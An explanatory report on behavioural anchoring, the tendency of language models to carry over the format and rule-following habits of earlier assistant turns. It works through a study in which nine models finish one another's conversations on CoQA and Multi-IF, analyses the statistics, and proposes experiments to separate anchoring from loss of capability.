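# Behavioural anchoring in language models: why a model keeps the format and constraint-following habits of earlier turns

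## What does a model inherit from the earlier turns of a conversation?

Behavioural anchoring is a language model's tendency to keep the format of the earlier replies in a conversation, and to follow or ignore the user's rules as those replies did, even when the model would behave differently in a new conversation. For example, if the earlier replies wrapped every answer in tags or ignored a rule the user set at the beginning, the next reply may do the same.

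The term "anchoring" in this sense comes from Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, a short study from the research group of the bank NatWest and University College London. They had one model finish conversations that another model had begun, and proposed anchoring as the reason for many of the failures that followed. That study is the only direct evidence, and most other relevant evidence comes from research on related problems.

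### How software stores a chat

A language model receives a chat as one long string, although it looks to the user like an exchange between two parties. The model reads the string as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many of the freely available models, stresses that training a model for chat does not change this process.

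The software stores the chat as a list of messages, each with a role and content. System messages contain the developer's standing instructions and usually come first. User messages contain what the person typed, and assistant messages contain the replies. Before each new reply, formatting code called a chat template joins the list into a single string, with markers between the messages.

The markers differ from model to model. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct are both built on the same base model, but Zephyr's template puts a role label before every message, while Mistral's brackets only the user's messages, so the assistant's reply is the text between them. Many templates also add a final marker that opens an assistant turn. Without it, Hugging Face warns, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

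The model also retains nothing between turns. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request as independent and stateless, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history every time. (An API is the interface through which a program calls a model.) Both companies can store the history on their own servers for convenience, but the model still has to process it. OpenAI, for example, bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input. By the tenth turn, the model's input therefore includes its nine earlier replies as text.

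For most models, nothing in the conversation text identifies who wrote the earlier replies. Each reply is labelled "assistant" whether the same model, a competitor's model or a person wrote it.

A partial exception is the private notes that some models write to work through a problem before they answer. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that notes from the company's newer models are tied to the model that made them. For instance, Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read Claude Fable 5.1's notes, so the API drops them if a conversation moves from Fable to Opus. A model that takes over can therefore inherit the wording of the earlier replies without any of the reasoning that led to them.

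### What the prefix carries

The prefix is all the user messages and assistant replies that come before the reply a model is about to write. If a different model takes over partway through the conversation, the point where it does so is called the handoff. The prefix model wrote the assistant replies before the handoff, and the suffix model writes the ones after it.

Some of what the suffix model gets this way is information, such as a document the user pasted in, a budget, or a rule like "answer in French". It should use all of this, because it couldn't hold a useful conversation without it.

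The prefix also contains answers that the assistant has, in a sense, committed to. In one test, Khraishi and colleagues had models answer a series of questions about a passage. An earlier reply might already have settled which person a pronoun referred to. The researchers interpret the scores as evidence that the suffix model sometimes stayed consistent with such choices instead of going back to the passage, although the passage was still in the prefix.

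A model also inherits a protocol, which is the pattern in how earlier replies are formatted and how they treat the user's constraints. It covers tags, length and language, and whether the replies keep following an old rule or drop it without saying so. Often nobody has stated the protocol, but a language model can pick it up from the replies alone.

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights (the numbers learned in training). This is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt lists three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the model will usually supply the French. Earlier assistant replies can work as examples in the same way. Part of the mechanism is probably induction heads, components that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

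### An invented example

Suppose a user asks how to look after a cast-iron pan and wants the answer without commas. The model replies, "After cooking, rinse the pan with hot water, dry it on the stove, and rub in a little oil." That has three commas, but the user doesn't object and asks for a version of at most fifteen words. The second reply is "Rinse it hot, dry it on the stove, then oil it lightly." It meets the length limit but still has two commas. The user then asks for the answer to end with the sentence "Never use the dishwasher." All three rules now apply, and a new model writes the third reply.

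One reply that continues the protocol is "Rinse it hot, dry it well, then oil it. Never use the dishwasher." It has the right ending and, at thirteen words, stays within the length limit, as the previous reply did. It also breaks the comma rule, as both previous replies did.

A reply that overrides the protocol could be almost the same: "Rinse it hot then dry it well and oil it. Never use the dishwasher." This reply has fourteen words, no commas and the right ending.

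The conversation follows the format of Multi-IF, a published test that Khraishi and colleagues also used. Each of the test's three turns adds rules that a program can check, such as length, casing or required keywords, and the last reply passes only if it satisfies every rule so far. The first version of the third reply would therefore fail, even though it did exactly what the user had just asked.

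The commas alone do not prove anchoring. Some models would have used them anyway, because they fail to follow a rule from two turns back whatever the earlier replies look like. Behavioural anchoring therefore means that the model continues the protocol in the prefix, or fails to override it, *although it can do otherwise*. The term applies to the pan conversation only if the same model keeps the comma rule when the earlier replies have not broken it.

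The definition of behavioural anchoring doesn't require a change of model mid-conversation. A model that writes every reply also gets its own earlier replies back as text, and could keep using commas because those replies contain them. A change of model makes the effect easier to detect, because an experimenter can hold the user's messages fixed and vary who wrote the earlier replies.

Anchoring can also help when the earlier replies follow the rule. If the two bad replies are replaced with two that have no commas, a weaker model that would otherwise have broken the rule by the third turn has two correct examples to imitate, and it may comply without keeping track of the rule. Khraishi and colleagues found that some handoffs lowered the suffix model's score while others raised it, and on Multi-IF the largest changes were improvements. They suggest that a strong prefix model can establish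 a compliant format that a weaker one then continues.

### The other anchoring

Psychologists have long used "anchoring" for a different effect, the bias that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, in which an arbitrary number shifts a person's later estimate towards itself. Language models show a version of this bias, and in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) use this report's term, "behavioral anchoring", for the shift in a model's numerical answers.

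Their experiment shows how different the two are. They gave four models from the Qwen and Llama families 100 factual questions with numerical answers, each with nine options. Before each question they put a sentence about a slot machine that contained an irrelevant number. For a question whose true answer was 27 days, the number was 15 in one version and 49 in another. In the control version, a string of Xs replaced the number. All four models' answers moved towards the slot machine's number. The effect was strongest in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose average answer fell by about 14% of the range of options after a low number and rose by about 20% after a high one.

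The slot machine is irrelevant to the question, so any influence it has on the answer is an error. An earlier reply in the same conversation is usually relevant to the next one, and the user often wants its format copied. The slot machine also affects a quantity, while an earlier reply affects how the model writes and treats rules. The results of Owusu and colleagues support the general point that context can move a model off an answer it would otherwise favour, but they are not evidence that a model keeps the format of earlier turns.

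### When a model meets replies it did not write

The companies' own documentation shows that these handoffs happen more often than a casual user would guess, but it doesn't measure how they affect the replies.

Upgrades are the simplest case. OpenAI retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT in February 2026, and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that conversations begun with them continue on newer equivalents from the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 series. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* warns users that tone or style may change when an old conversation carries over. Anchoring would work against that change, since a new model continuing a long GPT-4o conversation has GPT-4o's replies in its context as examples of style.

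Fallbacks are harder for users to anticipate. ChatGPT automatically moves users on its $200 plan to GPT-5.6 Thinking when they reach the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Automated safety checks can also trigger a switch. When they flag certain requests to Opus 5, a less capable model answers by default and stays for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

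For developers who turn on the equivalent feature, the model can change partway through a reply. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that if the first model stops while its text is already streaming to the user, the second model continues from the partial text. By then, the first model may already have chosen the answer's format.

Developers sometimes write the earlier replies themselves. OpenAI illustrates its interface with a knock-knock joke in which the developer has typed the assistant's "Who's there?", and Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. Developers can use such replies to show a model the format they want, in which case they intend the anchoring. Writing the opening words of the *new* reply is a separate technique called prefilling, which Anthropic's models after the Claude 4.5 generation no longer accept. Engineers may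 also replay old transcripts through a new model before they adopt it, as Khraishi and colleagues recommend, and the new model then has to continue from its predecessor's replies.

Finally, routing means that software chooses the model according to the request. ChatGPT has done this one message at a time. In a September 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that sensitive or emotional conversations might switch temporarily to a different model mid-chat. He compared this to how ChatGPT already sent harder questions to its reasoning models. OpenAI later removed its general router for free users and those on a $5 subscription, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

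The automatic mode in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, still routes requests among models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and users can override the choice for any single response, according to GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026). GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* says the aim is to send straightforward tasks to cheap, fast models and keep the expensive ones for hard problems.

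But Copilot's router does not switch models at every turn. GitHub's *Getting more from each token* explains that the router picks a model on the first turn and picks again only after Copilot has summarised the older turns. GitHub chose this timing to save money, because a provider can reuse its stored computation for a prefix only if the same model has already processed that prefix. The timing probably also means that the new model sees less of the previous model's formatting, because a summary can keep the facts and the user's rules without keeping the format of the replies.

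## What happened when one model finished another model's conversation?

Khraishi and colleagues had nine models finish one another's conversations to find out how switching models mid-conversation affects the reply. Three of the models were from OpenAI (GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2), two from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash) and two from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5). The other two, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen-2.5-72B, were from Chinese companies.

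Any of the nine models could begin a conversation and any could finish it, which makes 81 combinations. In nine of them, the same model began and finished the conversation, and its score is its no-switch baseline; the other 72 are handoffs. The researchers ran all 81 combinations on 200 randomly chosen conversations from each of two published tests.

The suffix model wrote only the last reply. Both tests fix the user's messages in advance, so a handoff differed from the baseline only in the earlier assistant replies. The researchers generated each prefix once, saved it and gave the same text to all nine suffix models. On the test with ten questions per conversation, this reduced the number of replies to generate from 162,000 to 32,400. It also means that any two suffix models compared after GPT-5-nano had read the same GPT-5-nano replies.

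For a prefix model A, a suffix model B and a conversation *e*, the effect of the handoff is

δ(*e*) = *s*(A→B, *e*) − *s*(B→B, *e*)

where *s*(A→B, *e*) is the score when B finishes A's conversation and *s*(B→B, *e*) is the score when B writes the whole conversation itself. On a pass-or-fail test, δ is 1 if B passes only after the handoff, −1 if it passes only on its own, and 0 if the result is the same both ways. The average of δ over all the conversations is the switch effect, written Δ.

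Because this formula compares B only with itself, a positive switch effect doesn't mean the switch was a good idea. On one test, GPT-5-nano's pass rate rose from 33.3% to 41.9% when it finished conversations that Gemini 3 Flash had begun. But Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate was 50% when it finished them itself.

### Ten questions about a passage

Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) built *CoQA*, a test of conversational question answering, by pairing online workers. One worker asked questions about a short passage and the other answered them. The pairs produced 127,000 questions in about 8,000 conversations. In one passage, Jessica is turning 80, and her granddaughter Annie, her daughter Melanie and Melanie's husband Josh are coming to visit. The questioner asks whether Jessica plans to have any visitors, then "How many?", then "Who?"

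Nobody could answer a question like "Who?" without the earlier turns. In a sample of 150 questions, Reddy and colleagues found that about 70% referred back to the conversation. On questions of only one or two words, people scored 19.9 out of 100 when they saw no earlier turns, 79.8 when they saw the turn just before, and 86.4 when they saw the whole conversation. A good suffix model therefore has to rely on the earlier replies in this test, but it can make mistakes by relying on them too much.

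Khraishi and colleagues used the first ten questions of each conversation and scored only the tenth answer. The passage stayed in the model's input throughout. They told the models to put each answer inside a tag, but their scoring program could still read an answer if the tag was missing.

They also changed the original test, in which Reddy and colleagues supplied the correct human answers as the conversation so far. Here the suffix model saw the prefix model's own answers, including its mistakes. Suppose the passage names three visitors, but the prefix model answered "Two" to "How many?" A suffix model then asked "Who?" can name two visitors to stay consistent, or go back to the passage and name all three.

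The score, called F1, measures how closely the words of a reply match those of a reference answer. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. The reference answer to "Who?" is "Annie, Melanie and Josh". The reply "Annie and Melanie" leaves out Josh and scores 0.86. "Her visitors are Annie, Melanie and Josh" is complete and correct but scores 0.73, because three of its seven words are not in the reference.

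Because the human answers average under three words, this quirk means that a suffix model that copied short answers from the prefix could score higher without understanding the passage any better, and one that copied long answers could score lower. Khraishi and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so their scores can't distinguish copied wordiness from consistency with earlier answers, which is the explanation they favour.

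### Three turns of rules

The second test, *Multi-IF* (2024), is the source of the format in the cast-iron pan example. He, Jin and colleagues started with prompts from an older test, *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). For each later turn, they picked a type of rule at random and had a language model phrase it as a user's request. They then removed conversations whose rules contradicted each other, using the same model first and then human reviewers. The finished test has 4,501 conversations in eight languages. In one, the user first forbids commas and then asks for the whole response in English and in capital letters.

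To pass, the third reply had to meet every rule given so far. Khraishi and colleagues used strict scoring, which checks the whole reply, while the looser version discards the first sentence before checking. Models often open with a harmless, polite line like "Certainly, here is the revised version". Under strict scoring, that line breaks the capital-letters rule if it is in ordinary lower case, which can make the whole conversation fail.

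Khraishi and colleagues note that the switch effect on Multi-IF also reflects how well the prefix model followed the early rules, so some of the effect may not be anchoring.

### Three handoffs, counted

Three of the Multi-IF results show the range of what happened:

| Handoff | Suffix model alone | After the handoff | Switch effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5-nano | 0.333 (66 passes) | 0.465 (92 passes) | +0.131 |
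| GPT-5-nano to Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.429 (85 passes) | 0.354 (70 passes) | −0.076 |
| GPT-5-mini to Gemini 3 Flash | 0.500 (99 passes) | 0.439 (87 passes) | −0.061 |

The number of passes can be calculated from each published rate. All six rates correspond to passes out of 198, not 200, so two conversations apparently weren't scored.

In the first row, GPT-5-nano gained 26 passes, the largest effect on either test. Its new score of 0.465 equals Sonnet's no-switch baseline, so the small model finished Sonnet's conversations as successfully as Sonnet did.

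In the second row, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 15 fewer conversations when it continued from the replies of the prefix model, GPT-5-nano. Gemini 3 Flash passed 12 fewer when it continued from GPT-5-mini's replies. These are net figures, so Haiku may have failed more than 15 conversations that it would otherwise have passed, and passed some that it would otherwise have failed.

### How much could be luck?

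A different 200 conversations would have given somewhat different numbers. Khraishi and colleagues estimated how different using the bootstrap, a method *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval* (2022) describes. The researcher draws conversations at random from the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new list is as long as the old one. Some conversations appear several times and others never. The average of δ over the new list is one estimate of the switch effect. Khraishi and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times for each handoff, at the low end of the 1,000 to 5,000 repetitions usually considered enough for a 95% interval.

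The 95% confidence interval is roughly the range that holds the middle 95% of those averages. The researchers used a refinement listed in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, as "bias-corrected and accelerated". It adjusts the ends of the range for bias and for a lopsided spread. If the interval excludes zero, the effect counts as significant at the 95% level.

Each draw keeps a conversation's two scores together, and the third row of the table shows why this matters. Suppose Gemini 3 Flash had scored 50.0% on one set of 198 conversations and 43.9% on a completely different set. The formula for separate samples in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, would then put a margin of about ten points on either side of the difference, and a drop of six points would mean very little. But both scores come from the same conversations, and some conversations are hard whoever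 began them. The variance of a difference is

Var(*s*₁ − *s*₂) = Var(*s*₁) + Var(*s*₂) − 2 Cov(*s*₁, *s*₂)

and the last term, the covariance, is large when the two scores tend to rise and fall together. Subtracting it removes the noise that comes from having drawn easy or hard conversations. After this the Gemini drop is significant even at the 99% level.

The drop for Haiku is larger but significant only at the 95% level. This is probably because more of Haiku's conversations changed result, some for the better and some for the worse, which makes the average less certain.

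Handoffs had a significant effect at the 95% level in 16 of 72 cases on CoQA and 18 of 72 on Multi-IF. If no handoff had any effect, about 3.6 cases on each test (5% of 72) would reach that level by chance, so some of the effects are almost certainly real.

The results are not independent, though, so there is less evidence than the counts suggest. The eight handoffs to GPT-5-nano all use the same baseline of 66 passes. If that baseline was low by chance, all eight switch effects would be too high. Seven of these eight effects are among the 18 significant results on Multi-IF, and another six of the 18 are for handoffs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It is safer to treat those 13 results as two findings, one about each model.

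A handoff without a significant effect may still be harmful. On Multi-IF, no effect smaller than five points was significant at the 95% level, so a real loss of three points would probably have gone undetected.

The researchers also set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose the most likely token. Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise, because it turns a slight preference for one answer into a certainty. In one of Miller's examples, it triples the smallest variance an experimenter can reach. At ordinary temperature settings, the same prefixes might have produced effects of a different size.

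### Which models gained and which lost

Averaged over all 72 handoffs, scores improved slightly, by 2.0 points for the Multi-IF pass rate and 0.4 points out of 100 for CoQA. Of the 18 significant effects on Multi-IF, 16 were gains, and the two losses were the Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash results above. CoQA was more evenly split, with nine significant gains and seven significant losses.

The effects on CoQA were also smaller. The largest loss was 4.5 points, when DeepSeek-v3.2 took over from GPT-5-nano, and the largest gain was 4.2, when GPT-5-nano took over from Gemini 3 Flash. In their abstract, Khraishi and colleagues call the effects comparable to the gap between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini when each works alone. That is fair for Multi-IF, where the gap is 10 points and the largest effect is 13, but on CoQA the gap is nearly 7 points, well above the largest handoff effect.

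The averages for each model on Multi-IF, calculated from the published effects, show who gained:

| Model | Pass rate alone | Average change when it finishes others' conversations | Average change in others when they finish its conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 33.3% | +10.0 | −1.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 34.3% | +3.3 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.9% | +6.6 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 39.9% | +0.9 | +2.5 |
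| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.9% | −2.0 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.4% | +2.2 | −0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.5% | −2.5 | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.5% | +0.3 | +3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | −1.1 | +3.4 |

The three models with the lowest pass rates gained the most from finishing other models' conversations. This fits the researchers' suggestion that weaker models benefit from a strong prefix model's example. Some of the gain may also be regression to the mean. If a model's baseline is low by chance, the model looks weaker than it is and its gains look larger, because they are measured from that baseline.

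A better model's example can't be the only thing that helped GPT-5-nano. Its second-largest gain, 12 points, came from continuing the conversations of Qwen-2.5-72B, which is not a strong model on this test and had a pass rate only one point above GPT-5-nano's. Perhaps GPT-5-nano's own earlier replies were unusually bad for it, or perhaps its baseline came out low, but we can't tell which from the totals.

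Khraishi and colleagues also report that switches within the GPT-5 family had almost no effect on CoQA, and they suggest that shared conventions make such handoffs smoother. I would not put much weight on family resemblance here, because GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 hardly changed on CoQA after any prefix model. GPT-5.2 never moved by more than a point. On Multi-IF, three of the six switches within the family had significant effects, including a gain of nearly 11 points when GPT-5-nano took over from GPT-5.2.

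### Separating the two models' contributions

To summarise the 72 effects on each test, Khraishi and colleagues fitted a simple additive model:

Δ(A→B) = μ + α(A) + β(B) + ε(A, B)

Here μ is the average effect over all handoffs. The prefix influence α(A) is how much model A tends to help or harm the models that continue its text, and the suffix susceptibility β(B) is how much model B tends to gain or lose when it continues other models' text. Both are relative to the average model, so the nine α values sum to zero, and so do the nine β values. The residual ε is the remaining effect, which is specific to each pair.

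The handoff from GPT-5-nano to Claude Haiku 4.5 shows how the sum works. Fitting the model to the published Multi-IF effects gives an average μ of +0.020, a prefix influence of −0.026 for GPT-5-nano and a suffix susceptibility of −0.040 for Haiku. Together they predict

0.020 − 0.026 − 0.040 = −0.046

or about nine lost passes. The observed effect was −0.076, or 15 lost passes. The residual is therefore −0.030, which means that this pair did worse by about six conversations than the two models' general tendencies would suggest.

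The researchers tested the fit by leaving out one handoff at a time and predicting it from the other 71. The predictions accounted for 70% of the variance on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. (Without leaving anything out, the figures are 83% and 85%, but a model always looks better on the data that shaped it.)

On Multi-IF, most of the pattern comes from the model that finished the conversation (the suffix model) rather than the one that began it (the prefix model). Susceptibility ranges from −0.042 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +0.078 for GPT-5-nano, while the range of prefix influence is about a third as wide.

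That does not show that susceptibility is a fixed trait. Leaving out one handoff to GPT-5-nano still leaves seven others that share its baseline. If that baseline was too high or too low by chance, all eight results would shift in the same direction, which would make the omitted one easier to predict. Comparing the two tests is more informative, and susceptibility hardly carried over from one to the other, with a correlation of about 0.2. Haiku, for example, was among the models that gained most from other models' prefixes on CoQA and among those that lost most on Multi-IF.

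Prefix influence correlated at about 0.6 between the two tests, and Khraishi and colleagues conclude that it transfers more consistently. But with only nine models, a single one can change the correlation a lot. GPT-5-nano had the lowest prefix influence on both tests, and without it the correlation calculated from the published effects falls to about 0.2 as well. The safer conclusion is that GPT-5-nano's replies were poor material to continue from on both tests.

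### The step from scores to anchoring

Khraishi and colleagues introduce anchoring as an interpretation of the Multi-IF results. They write that the patterns "suggest that many switch-induced failures in Multi-IF arise from behavioral anchoring" rather than from "a loss of underlying capability".

Gemini 3 Flash passed 99 conversations when it wrote all three replies and 87 when GPT-5-mini wrote the first two. Gemini's weights and the user's requests were the same both times, so the drop plausibly came from the earlier replies.

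But earlier replies can hurt later ones in several ways, and no condition in the experiment tested anchoring directly. For instance, the researchers did not keep the content of a prefix and change only its format. They also do not report which rules the last replies broke, or whether the prefix model had already broken the same ones. It would point to anchoring if Haiku used commas after GPT-5-nano had used them, but not if Haiku missed a word limit that GPT-5-nano had respected. The pass rate cannot distinguish these cases because each counts as one failure.

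Only two of the significant effects on Multi-IF were losses, so the word "failures" also describes a fairly small part of the results. The gains could come from anchoring on good replies, but the experiment did not isolate that explanation either.

### Later switches, little reasoning, older models

Every handoff came just before the last reply, so the suffix model had no later turns in which to recover or drift further from the user's rules. An earlier switch might do less harm because there would be fewer replies to copy, or more harm because a bad start could affect more of the later replies. Khraishi and colleagues leave earlier switches to future work, and *The Handoff Tax* (2026) has since compared early, middle and late switches in AI agents.

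The researchers also set reasoning effort to low for the models that have such a setting, which could have affected the results considerably. He and colleagues tested 14 models on Multi-IF without any handoffs and measured how often a model followed a rule it had broken in the previous turn. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, the two that reasoned privately before answering, did best, though they repaired only about a quarter of the broken rules. He and colleagues attribute the better performance to private reasoning. If that is right, the models in the handoff experiment might have overridden more bad prefixes at a higher reasoning setting.

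Nearly all of the nine models date from 2025, and Qwen-2.5-72B dates from 2024, so none belongs to the GPT-6 or Claude 5 generations. The size of any particular effect, such as Haiku's loss when it took over conversations from GPT-5-nano, is unlikely to carry over to their successors. The method can be repeated on newer models, and the researchers propose that companies do this.

### Replaying old conversations

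Khraishi and colleagues recommend that a company record which model wrote each turn and watch the first replies after a switch most closely. An average over all replies could hide a problem that appears only just after a switch.

They suggest that a company run a "handoff regression" before an upgrade. The company takes the beginnings of old conversations, has the candidate model write the next reply, and estimates the switch effect for each pair of models. It can then avoid the risky pairs or look for pairs in which the handoff helps. A company with nine models would have 72 pairs to watch, and the additive model reduces these to nine prefix influences and nine suffix susceptibilities. Pairs with large residuals, like GPT-5-nano and Haiku, would still need a separate check. Since susceptibility hardly carried over from CoQA to Multi-IF, a company would also have to measure it on its own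 tasks.

Calculating the switch effect requires a baseline in which the candidate model writes every reply. This is easy to get in CoQA and Multi-IF, because the user's messages are fixed. It is harder with real conversations, because users react to what the assistant wrote. A user might say "make the second point shorter", which makes no sense if the candidate's own first reply had no second point. A company can still score the replies that follow a real prefix, but it needs scripted conversations or a simulated user to calculate the switch effect.

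For pairs of models that do badly, Khraishi and colleagues propose simple remedies, such as giving the new model a short instruction at the handoff. They did not test whether such an instruction works.

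## How can anchoring be told apart from a loss of capability?

Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 15 fewer Multi-IF conversations when GPT-5-nano had written the first two replies. Anchoring is one possible reason, but a worse result after a handoff can have others. Suppose a new model takes over the cast-iron pan conversation, in which the user forbids commas at the start, and the conversation fails the test. Any of the following could explain it:

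- The third reply has commas because both earlier replies did. This is anchoring.
- The model lost track of the comma rule when the user asked for something newer. It would have done so even if the earlier replies had no commas.
- The model can't reliably satisfy three rules at once, even when all three are in one message.
- The earlier replies divided the advice into three short steps (rinse, dry, oil), and a sentence that lists three steps tends to have commas. The model inherited the content, not the protocol.
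- The third reply has no commas at all, but the score also counts the commas in the earlier replies.
- The model uses commas in some attempts and not in others, and this was an unlucky attempt.

Khraishi and colleagues presumably use "loss of capability" to mean that the model could not satisfy the rules at that point in the conversation, whatever its earlier replies looked like. This would include both forgetting the rule and failing to follow three rules at once.

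The no-switch baseline partly controls for weak capability. A model that struggles to follow three rules at once will struggle after its own replies as well as after another model's, so the weakness lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. It could still affect the difference if the prefix model made the task harder, for instance by writing much longer replies.

Chance is harder to rule out. If handoffs had no effect, about 1.8 of the 72 (2.5%) would still show a significant loss at the 95% level, and Multi-IF had two. The drop for Gemini 3 Flash is the better candidate for a real loss, because it is also significant at the 99% level, where about 0.4 losses would be expected by chance. There are too many significant gains to explain by chance, but Khraishi and colleagues attributed the failures on Multi-IF, not the gains, to anchoring.

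### Does the score count earlier failures?

A prefix model's success in following the early rules could affect the Multi-IF score in two ways. The suffix model reads the early replies, so they may influence what it writes. The score may also include the early replies, in which case a handoff could change the score without changing the third reply.

The second possibility could produce large effects. Suppose the suffix model's own first two replies pass in 60% of conversations, its third reply also passes in 60%, and the two are independent. A score over all three replies would be

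0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

Now a better prefix model writes the first two replies and passes them 80% of the time, while the third reply passes 60% of the time as before:

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

The score rises by 12 points, almost as much as the largest effect in the experiment, even though the earlier replies have not influenced the third. A worse prefix model would produce an equally spurious loss.

It matters which replies a Multi-IF score covers. He and colleagues, who created Multi-IF, define a pass as a conversation "whose every instruction, from the first user turn to the current turn," the model follows correctly. This definition doesn't specify which replies must follow each instruction. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), which presents a single-turn test of the same skill, describes Multi-IF as checking that models follow all instructions throughout the entire conversation. That wording slightly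 favours the reading that the score covers every reply.

But the rest of the analysis by He and colleagues suggests that the score for the third turn covers only the third reply. They calculate a forgetting ratio, the share of rules that a model followed in one turn and broke in the next. In their example, the first reply obeys a ban on commas and the second breaks it. To find such cases, their program has to check each new reply against all the old rules, and the third-turn score is probably the result of that check on the third reply.

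Khraishi and colleagues scored replies with a program written for the older, single-turn test on which Multi-IF is based, instead of Multi-IF's own scoring code. A single-turn checker takes one reply and a list of rules, so the simplest way to use it would have been to give it the third reply and every rule so far.

In the published results, when GPT-5-nano wrote the first two replies, the pass rate ranged from 33.3%, when GPT-5-nano or Qwen-2.5-72B wrote the third, to 49.0%, when Gemini 3 Flash did. All nine suffix models had the same first two replies, so the whole spread must come from the third. The score therefore can't depend mainly on early failures, but it could still cover all three replies, since such a score would also vary with the model that wrote the last one.

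GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash provide a clearer test, because each did better after the other's early replies than after its own. GPT-5-mini's pass rate rose from 43.4% to 49.5%, and Gemini's from 35.9% to 40.9%. Scoring alone would not produce both gains. If the score covered all three replies and they had no influence on one another, each model could gain only if the other's early replies passed more often than its own, which cannot be true for both.

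This evidence is limited because Gemini's gain is significant only at the 90% level and its baseline may have come out low by chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash and five other models also gained from each other's early replies, but all of those pairs share the same Gemini baseline.

The score probably covers only the third reply, so early failures affect it through the suffix model's context. Publishing the result for each rule and each reply would show whether this is correct.

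Even then, a gain after a handoff may not come from the protocol. In one Multi-IF conversation, the user asks for a poem in four labelled sections that ends with an exact sentence, and then asks for the entire response in capitals. A suffix model that receives a correct poem can copy it in capitals, which keeps the sections and the ending. If the poem has only three sections, the model has to notice the mistake and write a fourth. The gain from receiving a correct poem is therefore closer to reusing a good draft than to imitating a way of treating rules.

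### Six tests

The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes one part of the conversation:

| Test | What anchoring predicts | What lost capability predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the same request in a fresh conversation, with every rule in one message | The model obeys | The model still fails |
| Delete, shorten or replace the earlier assistant replies (history removal) | The model obeys more often | Little changes |
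| Repeat the rule just before the reply | Some improvement, but more failures after replies that broke the rule than after replies that kept it | Equally many failures after either kind of reply |
| Vary the number of earlier turns | More replies that break the rule make failure likelier, and more that keep it make failure rarer | Failures rise with length, whichever kind of reply the experimenter adds |
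| Score each rule separately | The new reply breaks the rules that the earlier replies broke | The new reply breaks the rules that this model usually breaks |
| Keep the content of the earlier replies but change their format | The format of the new reply changes too | Nothing changes |

If a model fails a task in an ongoing conversation but passes it in a fresh one, it is capable of the task, which is part of the definition of anchoring. The pass doesn't show why the model failed before, because a fresh conversation removes the old format, the old content and the distance between the rule and the reply all at once. A model that failed because the rule was too far back would also pass.

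The fresh request also has to contain all the rules. *When Instructions Multiply* reports that compliance falls as the number of instructions grows, even when they arrive in a single message. So a model that avoids commas when that is the only rule may still fail when it also has to follow rules about the length and the ending.

Removing the model's earlier replies is more precise, because the user's messages can stay in place. But deleting those replies can leave a request like "make it shorter" with nothing to refer to, so replacing them is often better. The most informative replacement keeps the content and changes only the format.

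In the pan conversation, the first reply could become "After cooking rinse the pan with hot water. Dry it on the stove and rub in a little oil." The second could become "Rinse it hot then dry it on the stove and oil it lightly." Both give the same advice as before, without commas. The experimenter would generate the third reply many times with the same model, after both the original prefix and the rewritten one. If commas appeared in 70% of the replies after the original prefix and in 10% after the rewritten one, the format of the earlier replies would account for the 60-point difference. If forgetting the rule were the only cause, the two rates would be about the same.

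Repeating the rule mainly helps to identify forgetting. A model that has forgotten the comma rule should recover almost completely after a reminder, even if its earlier replies are full of commas. An anchored model may also improve, because the reminder gives the instruction more weight against the examples, so improvement alone is weak evidence of forgetting. The experimenter has to compare the reminder's effect after replies that followed the rule with its effect after replies that broke it.

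Khraishi and colleagues could run a version of the rule-by-rule test on replies they already have. Each of their conversations exists with nine different sets of early replies, some of which will have kept a given rule while others broke it. They could compare Haiku's third reply after the two kinds of prefix. The rule, the conversation and the suffix model would all be the same, so the difficulty of the rule would largely cancel out. The comparison would be imperfect, since early replies that broke the rule might also be longer or worse in other ways.

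Results from He and colleagues, which predate studies of handoffs, provide a hint. In their test, models repaired at best about a quarter of the rules they had broken. This low rate fits anchoring, because a reply that breaks a rule is a bad example for the next one. But it also fits a lack of capability, because the rules a model has already broken are more likely to be the ones it can't follow. Their forgetting ratio counts cases where the previous reply kept a rule and the next one broke it. Anchoring does not readily explain these failures, because the model had a good example to follow.

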